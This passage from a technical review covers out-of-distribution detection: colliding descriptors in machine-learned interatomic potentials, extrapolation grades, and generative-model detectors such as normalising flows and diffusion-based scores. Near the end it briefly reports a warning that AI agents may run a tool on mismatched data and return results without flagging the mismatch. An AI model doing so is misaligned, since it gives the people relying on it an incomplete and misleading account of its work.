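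The carbon-centred model also had large errors for molecules near the line of exact collisions. Descriptors change smoothly as atoms move, so near an exact collision some pairs of molecules have almost equal descriptors but very different energies. These pairs are as hard to fit as activity cliffs.

To look for the effect in less contrived data, Pozdnyakov and colleagues computed energies for about three million random methane configurations, none of which formed an exactly colliding pair, and used descriptors for both the carbon and the hydrogens. The three-body model improved more and more slowly as the training set grew. With all the data, the four-body model's error was about 0.5 kcal/mol, 40% lower than the three-body model's. On small training sets, however, the three-body model could be more accurate. The collisions therefore limit how accurate a potential of this kind can become,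 but they hardly affect a rough one. *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors* (2026) adds that, in more complicated systems, it is hard to tell whether a low-order model does badly because of incompleteness or because of something else in its design.

### Collisions with more information

Four-body descriptors also fail to distinguish some environments. In one example, two identical irregular triangles of atoms lie at equal distances above and below the central atom, with one triangle twisted relative to the other. A seventh neighbour sits on the axis through their centres, above the central atom in one environment and the same distance below it in the other. Every tetrahedron that includes the upper position has a counterpart with the same edge lengths that includes the lower one, so the two environments have identical four-body descriptors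 even though no rotation or reflection maps one to the other.

Five-body descriptors separate this pair, but they remain nearly identical for some other environments that differ in geometry. *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations* (2026) constructed two environments with seven neighbours that differ by 2.1 Å in geometry but by only about 0.000001 in their five-body descriptors. Six-body descriptors distinguish them. The search used the coarsest possible description of distance, and a finer one partly separated these two environments.

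Descriptors centred on other atoms don't always solve the problem either. Pozdnyakov and colleagues give four structures that two-body descriptors centred on every atom can distinguish. But the structures contain only three kinds of environment in total, so a model that adds up atomic energies has only three adjustable numbers and in general can't fit all four total energies.

Graph neural networks pass messages between neighbouring atoms, so each atom's features come to reflect more of the structure. *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions* (2022) constructed pairs of whole structures that networks such as SchNet cannot tell apart because their messages use only distances. Each atom in one structure has a counterpart in the other with the same distances to the same types of atom, so both atoms receive identical messages in every round, even if the network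 connects every atom to every other.

### What this means for novelty checks

Many potentials with fixed descriptors use an extrapolation grade. In the version described by Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, the software first picks an "active set" of training environments whose descriptor vectors span the largest possible volume. It then writes the descriptor vector B of a new environment as a weighted sum of the vectors in this set. If A is the matrix whose rows are those vectors, the grade is the largest weight, ignoring its sign:

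γ = max over k of |(B A⁻¹)_k|

With an active set of (1, 0) and (0, 1), an environment at (0.5, 0.8) has a grade of 0.8 and counts as interpolation. One at (0.5, 3) has a grade of 3, which is above 1, so it counts as extrapolation. *The MLIP package* (2020) uses such a grade for active learning. The software collects the configurations whose grade exceeds a threshold, and researchers run new quantum calculations on them.

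Other checks use nearest-neighbour distances in the model's feature space, as in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026), or disagreement within an ensemble.

Suppose a potential uses three-body descriptors, P is in its training set, and Q appears in a simulation. The central atom of Q is then at distance zero from the training data in descriptor space. Its extrapolation grade is the same as P's, which is at most 1 by construction. In an ensemble that shares these descriptors, each member predicts the same energy for Q's central atom as for P's, so the spread of predictions is the same for both atoms. If only this atom is checked, active learning will never select Q for a new calculation.

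The argument doesn't cover every check. The outer atoms of Q have different descriptors from those of P, so a check on every atom may still flag the structure. The force predictions of an ensemble's members may also differ more for Q than for P, because forces depend on how the descriptors change as the atoms move, and two environments can have equal descriptors that change differently.

No published study seems to have run these novelty scores on pairs known to collide, so the conclusion that they would miss such pairs is an inference. For a score that uses only one atom's descriptors, this conclusion follows directly from the formula. How often such pairs would occur in a simulation is unknown. In tests on copper, the 2022 study found no structures with a low grade and a large error. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the study used a type of potential that can include high body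 orders, and a test set not designed to contain collisions would rarely include one.

### A collision inside a current potential

The closest test is in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026), which studied GRACE, a family of potentials that cover much of the periodic table. The last hidden layer of the tested network has 65 features, all computed from only 17 numbers. An environment with seven neighbours has 3 × 7 − 3 = 18 degrees of freedom, which is more than 17, so different environments with seven or more neighbours can have the same features. An image encoder with fewer outputs than inputs must have collisions for the same reason.

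To find examples, they took two unrelated clusters of 50 neighbours and moved the atoms of one until its central atom's features matched the other's to about one part in a billion. The two geometries still differed by about 5.9 Å. With six neighbours, which have only 15 degrees of freedom, the mismatch in features remained about a million times larger. When they tried to match the features of every atom at once, the search either failed or returned to the original geometry. The features of the other atoms therefore contained the information that the central atom's features had lost.

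They also compared novelty scores computed from different features. Each score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of training environments, scaled so that 1 marks the edge of the training data. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the force error on individual atoms and shows whether the score detected crystals stretched far beyond their normal spacing. The full basis is the set of 7,194 numbers from which the network computes the energy.

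| Score | Detects stretching | Correlation, data like the training set | Correlation, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | yes | 0.184 | 0.468 |
| Full basis, compressed to 128 numbers | no | 0.383 | 0.600 |
| The same, rescaled, with its size added | yes | 0.376 | 0.539 |
| Ensemble of three networks | yes | 0.722 | 0.846 |

Lysogorskiy and colleagues point out that the weak result for the hidden layer is consistent with collisions. Poor weighting of the features could also explain it.

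The compressed basis failed on stretching for a different reason. As neighbours move beyond the cutoff, all of its numbers approach zero. The sizes of the training vectors span many orders of magnitude, so a vector near zero lies close to the centre of a very broad distribution and the detector scores it as familiar. Adding the logarithm of the vector's size solves this. A change in size from 1 to 0.001 is tiny compared with a range that extends to 1,000, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a change from 1 to 1,000. The final version predicts force errors slightly less well than the compressed basis alone, so a developer who chose features by their correlation with force errors would have picked the version that can't detect stretched crystals.

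### Plotting distances under two descriptors

Pozdnyakov and colleagues propose an audit that needs no energies. For every pair of environments in a dataset, it plots the distance between their three-body descriptors against the distance between their four-body descriptors. The pair P and Q would appear at zero on the three-body axis and well above zero on the four-body axis. Near-collisions appear close to that point.

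In a database of silicon structures, the four-body distance was almost 30 times the three-body distance for some pairs when the cutoff was 2.8 Å, which covers only the closest neighbours. With a cutoff of 5 Å, it was at most twice as large. Near-collisions apparently become rarer when a longer cutoff includes more neighbours. The choice of descriptor made little difference to the predicted energies at either cutoff, so a pair that stands out in the plot does not necessarily cause a large error.

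The plot can't show differences that both descriptors miss, as in a comparison of two image encoders. The seven-neighbour pair above, for example, would be at zero on both axes. The number of pairs also grows quickly, to about five billion for 100,000 environments, but an auditor only needs the pairs that are closest under the descriptor that takes less compute.

The same comparison could serve as a second stage in a novelty check. When a new environment passes the three-body distance test, the software would compute its four-body distances to the training environments it resembles, and flag it if none of those distances is small. This would catch Q with a few extra calculations.

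### Descriptors that are provably complete

Increasing the body order until it includes all the neighbours would guarantee completeness but is impractical. Nigam, Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, found a cheaper way:

1. Pick two neighbours. Together with the central atom, they define a set of axes, provided the three are not in a line.
2. Record the positions of all the neighbours relative to these axes.
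3. Pass the record through a non-linear function.
4. Repeat for every pair of neighbours and add up the results.

Step 2 keeps the positions of all the neighbours together, which a list of triangles does not. For example, if the chosen atoms are at 0 and 45 degrees, the record has the other two at 135 and 180 degrees in P, but at 90 and 225 degrees in Q. The non-linear step has to come before the sum, because adding up the raw records gives ordinary four-body descriptors again. The proof of completeness assumes that the records are detailed enough and the non-linear function is flexible enough.

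They tested the idea on pairs of eight-atom boron clusters, where both clusters in a pair have identical four-body descriptors around one atom. All the models used only descriptors centred on that atom. The table gives their errors on 500 held-out pairs as a fraction of the natural spread, so an error of 1 on the energy difference is no better than predicting that both clusters have the same energy.

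| Input | Error on the pair's average energy | Error on the difference within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Four-body descriptors | 0.168 | 1.00 |
| New records, added before the non-linear step | 0.172 | 1.00 |
| Eight-body descriptors | 0.100 | 0.431 |
| New records, non-linear step first | 0.017 | 0.199 |

Eight-body descriptors include every atom in the cluster, but the error was still 0.431, partly because the software kept only a limited number of them. Even a complete set of descriptors may differ too little between two environments to be useful.

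Other complete methods fix the axes using the overall shape of the environment. Nigam and colleagues note that these methods often produce descriptors that change abruptly even when the atoms move smoothly, which is a serious problem for simulations that need smooth forces.

### Current potentials

Most recent potentials go far beyond three-body descriptors. MACE, a widely used network, combines three neighbours at a time in each of two layers (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*). The second layer adds three neighbours to each of the first three, so a single term can involve 3 + 3² = 12 bonds and 13 atoms. Many other networks pass directions as well as distances between atoms, which avoids the specific weakness of SchNet. Nigam and colleagues caution that networks of this kind are guaranteed to be complete only in the limit of infinite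 depth.

Standard rankings of potentials provide little information about collisions. Matbench Discovery, a leading benchmark, scores potentials on their predictions of crystal stability, thermal conductivity and relaxed structures. All its structures are bulk inorganic crystals, and none of its scores tests whether a potential can distinguish colliding environments.

A novelty check can also use a three-body descriptor when the potential uses a richer one. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble of MACE networks on ice and tested it on larger ice structures and on liquid water. It measured the novelty of the most uncertain atom with a SOAP descriptor, reduced to one direction that contains 37.2% of the variation in the training data. Novelty and force error both increased with system size. But two environments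 that differ only in the other directions get the same novelty score, even if the MACE networks distinguish them easily.

Developers can avoid this by computing the check from the potential's own features before they pass through a narrow layer. The new GRACE score does so with the full basis and adds at most about 6% to the computation a simulation requires. The score still depends on what the basis contains, so a joint distance plot against a higher-order descriptor would be a useful test before anyone relies on it.

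## Generative models: checking the input itself

Most of the checks so far compare inputs after an encoder or a descriptor has discarded some of their properties. A generative model instead learns what the raw inputs look like, without using the classifier or its labels. A detector built on this model flags an input if the model gives it a low probability density or cannot rebuild it accurately. In the first section's toy example, the model could learn that the second coordinate is always 0, and the detector could then flag the input (1, 50), which a detector limited to the first coordinate accepted.

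### Likelihood under a normalising flow

A normalising flow is an invertible network F that turns ordinary images into vectors z with a standard Gaussian distribution. It is built from coupling blocks like those in Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier. The log density of an image x is

log p(x) = log p_z(F(x)) + log |det ∂F/∂x|

where p_z is the Gaussian density. The last term, the volume term, measures how much F stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and F(x) = 2x, then x = 0.5 becomes z = 1, where the Gaussian density is 0.242. F stretches distances by a factor of 2, so p(0.5) = 2 × 0.242 = 0.484. Training adjusts F to make the density of the training images as high as possible. Researchers usually call p(x) the likelihood of the image.

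No two images have the same z, but the likelihood is a single number, and a great many different images share the same one.

### House numbers that score above the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so Glow assigned a typical house-number image a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

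A flow trained on clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833 bits) than to its own test images (2.958 bits). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, and averaging five flows did not remove it. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits.

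Glow was therefore much worse than guessing at detecting house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083. Reversing the rule, so that a high likelihood counts as strange, would raise this to 0.917, but the reversed rule would accept random noise, which the original rule detects perfectly.

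### The densest point is not a typical one

Part of the explanation applies even to a plain Gaussian. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image. The squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion lies within 50 units. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is

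exp(3,072/2) ≈ 10⁶⁶⁷

times the density at an ordinary sample. There are almost no samples near the centre because there is almost no space there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 55.

Now suppose a second dataset has the same centre but half the spread. Its samples lie about 28 units out, where the first Gaussian almost never produces samples, yet all of them have a higher density under the first Gaussian than its own samples do. Nalisnick and colleagues think something similar happens with the photographs. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. For a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues' approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, whatever the network's weights. They also moved the pixel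 values of both datasets towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose.

### Simple images and predictable pixels

Serrà and colleagues attribute the reversal to image complexity. They compressed images from a dozen datasets with standard lossless software and compared the file sizes with the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was below −0.9, so images that compress well get a high likelihood almost regardless of what they show. In a controlled test, they replaced blocks of random noise with their average colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew and the images became simpler.

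Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this preference to the coupling layers. If h is the value of a pixel that a layer transforms, the layer computes

z = (h + t) × eˢ

where a small network calculates t and s from the pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. The volume term grows by s, so training favours a large s, but a large s also makes z large and unlikely unless −t is close to h. In effect, the layer has to predict the pixel. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the best scale eˢ is 10, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log-likelihood. If it is off by only 0.01, the best scale is 100 and the gain is 4.6.

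Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in photographs, so a layer that has learned to copy from neighbours predicts house numbers as well as it predicts horses, or better if the image has large plain areas. Later layers can also recover pixels from information that earlier layers have encoded in other parts of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues made both shortcuts harder to use by passing the small network's calculations through a narrow layer. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. One trained on celebrity faces also improved, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

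The same flows can separate two datasets if they are trained to lower the likelihood of one of them, but maximising the likelihood of one dataset does not reward this separation. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model there is another with the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at any chosen set of other images. Both models have the same training score, so which one training finds depends on the network's design.

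### Would a perfect density model work?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to estimation error. If no house number could appear in CIFAR-10, the true density at every house number is zero, and a model that assigns house numbers high density is wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes the same point with a single Gaussian fitted to data it cannot describe. Suppose half the data lie close to −1 and half close to 1. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data.

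In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a failed likelihood test need not mean that the model is badly calibrated, because the model's typical samples may lie outside its densest region. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers a way to reconcile the two views. A flow can give simple images a very high density over such a tiny volume that their total probability is negligible. This would explain why the flow never generates them and why the reversal occurs only when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

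Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that density depends on the coordinates. If x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the value 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and the value 0.1 has a density of 0.2. Recording z = x² instead loses no information, but z has a density of 1 throughout that range, so x = 0.1 no longer looks stranger than x = 0.9.

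Their example with pixels is closer to practice. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread evenly over a 10 × 10 × 10 cube of colour values. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels fall within a 1 × 1 × 1 cube. They are a thousand times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so their density is the same. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a perfect density model would instead flag a few pixels of a particular dark grey.

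Zhang and colleagues can reply that a density of exactly zero stays zero in any reasonable coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Glow's gap, a factor of 10⁹⁹⁴, is also less robust than it looks, because it amounts to only 1.075 bits per dimension. It would vanish in coordinates that stretch the space around house numbers 2.1 times as much per dimension as the space around CIFAR-10 images. Coordinates that magnify small differences between neighbouring pixels would have this kind of effect.

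The two sides agree that detection requires an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without one, and Le Lan and Dinh want designers to state it openly.

### A better model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem in one dimension. Ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with its mean at minus infinity fits the ordinary data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as stranger and so reaches 0.921, the best possible. The perfect model scores lower because it also flags low values, while the unfamiliar data are mostly high, which nobody could know from the ordinary data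 alone.

They saw a similar conflict in flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected CIFAR-10 images poorly. Detection improved at first as likelihoods got higher, then got worse.

Extra detail in a model can also be unhelpful. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed makes any particular dog 100 times less likely than any particular cat. This difference is accurate but doesn't help a detector meant to flag other animals. That detector needs a coarser description that ignores breed, so someone must again decide which properties to discard.

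### Typicality, ratios and complexity corrections

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. With H for the average of −log p over ordinary inputs, it flags a batch of N inputs if

|(1/N) Σ −log p(xₙ) − H| > ε

This fixes the problem at the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is far too high to be typical. It works best on batches, because the average likelihood of many images varies less than the likelihood of one. But each batch must then contain only ordinary inputs or only unfamiliar ones.

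The test still misses out-of-distribution inputs that have an ordinary likelihood. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate at 55.4 and the other 3,071 at zero passes because it lies at the usual distance from the centre, even though one coordinate is 55 standard deviations out. Li and colleagues add that the choice of distance is arbitrary. If the test used the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for ordinary samples, the centre would look typical.

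A likelihood ratio compares two models,

r(x) = p(x) / p_background(x)

and flags inputs for which r is low. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, which answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection. The ratio can also cancel properties that both models treat alike, such as a plain black background. But the designer has to choose the background model, and that choice is a guess about what anomalies look like. In one version, which Serrà and colleagues attribute to Jie Ren and others, the background model learns from randomly altered copies of the training images.

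Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values, and a high score marks the image as strange. Take Glow's averages of 2.39 bits for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10, and suppose that the compressor needs 2.2 and 3.9 bits. The scores are then 0.19 and −0.44, so the house numbers now look stranger. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

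| Images tested | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The correction fixes the bias toward simple images. It helps much less with new objects in photographs of similar complexity, and the last row suggests that even those gains are inflated. Serrà and colleagues compared each set with Glow's training images, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 comes from Glow having already trained on the comparison images. With another model, PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 reached only 0.535 after the correction, and TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

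### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If it has trained only on ordinary images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the squared difference between the original and the copy. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can do the same job without a short code. The detector adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures the error:

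s(x) = average over noise ε of ‖D(αx + βε) − x‖²

Here D is the denoising network, and α and β set the proportions of image and noise.

Like likelihood, this score can be reversed. In the earlier example, the data lie near −1 and 1, and the anomaly is at 0. Heavy noise hides which cluster a value came from, so the network's output is close to 0. The error is then almost 1 for ordinary data and almost 0 for the anomaly. With little noise, the network moves every value to the nearer cluster, so the anomaly has the larger error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove this for data on two parallel sheets in many dimensions. They also show that the average difference in error between unfamiliar and ordinary inputs is the sum of two terms. The first reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second depends on which inputs are easier to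 denoise, and it can outweigh the first if the unfamiliar inputs are simple enough.

Li and colleagues found such a failure in a large model, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. Its training loss was a decent score for detecting iNaturalist's wild species but failed catastrophically on close-ups of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. (It works on a compressed version of each image, so even this is not strictly a check on the raw input.)

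### Diffusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors also measure how uncertain the denoiser is. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one. In the two-cluster example with a noise standard deviation of 2, a noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either cluster, so the variance of the clean value is 1. For a noisy value of 1, the variance is 0.94. The anomaly still scores higher than the ordinary data, although its reconstruction error would be lower at this noise level. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the two variances are 1 and about 0.001.

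This covariance is proportional to the slope of an ideal denoiser, which can be estimated by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. DUO measures the slope at an intermediate layer of the network, where Javid and colleagues expect differences that later layers may cancel, and adds the result to the reconstruction error. They compared 13 detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. The table gives some of these detectors' AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the training data, and their averages over all 12 pairs.

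| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.469 | 0.701 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.584 |
| Diffusion reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.897 |

The low likelihood row agrees with *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), which found that image complexity also dominates the likelihood of diffusion models. DUO largely solves the original house-number problem. It is also practical, taking 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reduced network evaluations by an order of magnitude compared with earlier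 methods, but its detector averaged only 0.756 in the same comparison.

Some of the results behind the average are poor. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, DUO scored 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on celebrity faces. In Bhuyan's tests, nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features scored above 0.9 when either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was the training set and the other supplied the out-of-distribution images. This is hardly a fair comparison of methods, because DINOv2 had learned from millions of other photographs and these diffusion models only from the training dataset. But an engineer can choose either, and a good pretrained encoder is the better choice for detecting new kinds of object in small photographs.

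DUO chooses the layer that responds most strongly to rotated and flipped versions of ordinary images, so it also assumes that these versions are a good stand-in for anomalies. That is sensible for faces, but a slide of colon tissue has no right way up, so the chosen layer might respond to a property that doesn't matter.

### Small anomalies and harmless changes

A generative model can detect properties that the classifier discarded, but its score gives roughly equal weight to every pixel. As in the first section's example with 512 features, it can easily miss an anomaly of five standard deviations in one coordinate. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, such an anomaly increases the squared distance from the mean by less than a third of its ordinary variation of 78. Increasing all the coordinates by 5%, as a slightly noisier camera might, adds about 315, or four times the ordinary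 variation. A detector based on this distance would reject the noisy photograph and accept the one with a severe local fault. Real models are more complicated, but likelihood and reconstruction error are both sums over the whole image, so variation in the other pixels can hide a hairline crack.

Detectors that use features can flag a scan with anomalies but don't show a doctor where they are. Mapping the reconstruction error pixel by pixel can help locate them. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative reconstructions to locate the anomalies that had made a liver-segmentation program fail. Replacing the squared pixel error with another distance improved the scores on abdominal CT scans.

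Another way to make the score depend on content is to fit the flow to features from a pretrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues used 1,792 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The flow detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73 when trained on CIFAR-10, and detection was nearly perfect when it was trained on faces or house numbers. But this detector again misses anything the pretrained network discards.

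A detector's reaction to noise or lighting is useful if the classifier's accuracy also falls. An engineer can check this by adding noise to labelled images.

### When a simple rule is enough

A rule can detect some anomalies without a learned model if the relevant property is recorded with the input or easy to compute, and the developers know its range in the training data. The models in *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* predict statistical thresholds for studies that pool brain-imaging experiments. They were inaccurate on only one real dataset, in which some experiments reported many more brain locations than any in the simulated training data. The developers had generated the training data, so they knew its exact limits. Among other conditions, the software now accepts only datasets with 10 to 150 experiments, none with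 more than 300 subjects.

Metadata can serve the same purpose. *Agentic genomics* warns that AI agents will run a program tested on short DNA reads on long-read data and return the results without flagging the mismatch. A rule could catch this by checking the recorded sequencing platform or the read lengths. The same article describes a classifier of healthy cells applied to diseased tissue, which a rule could catch only if someone had recorded the disease. Medical scan files normally include the type of scanner, so a similar rule could keep chest X-rays out of a program for colon slides, provided the label is correct. A rule could also check a molecule's text code for stereochemistry that the descriptors ignore.

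Rules of this kind are enough when the developers can list the faults they expect and each fault has a measurable sign, such as the wrong file type, a resolution too low to show a crack, or a sensor reading outside its physical range. They miss unusual combinations of ordinary values and new kinds of object, but they can catch faults that a sophisticated model gets wrong. For example, a covered camera lens produces an image of nearly one colour. A rule that measures how much the pixel values vary would reject it, whereas Glow gave such images a higher likelihood than any photograph.
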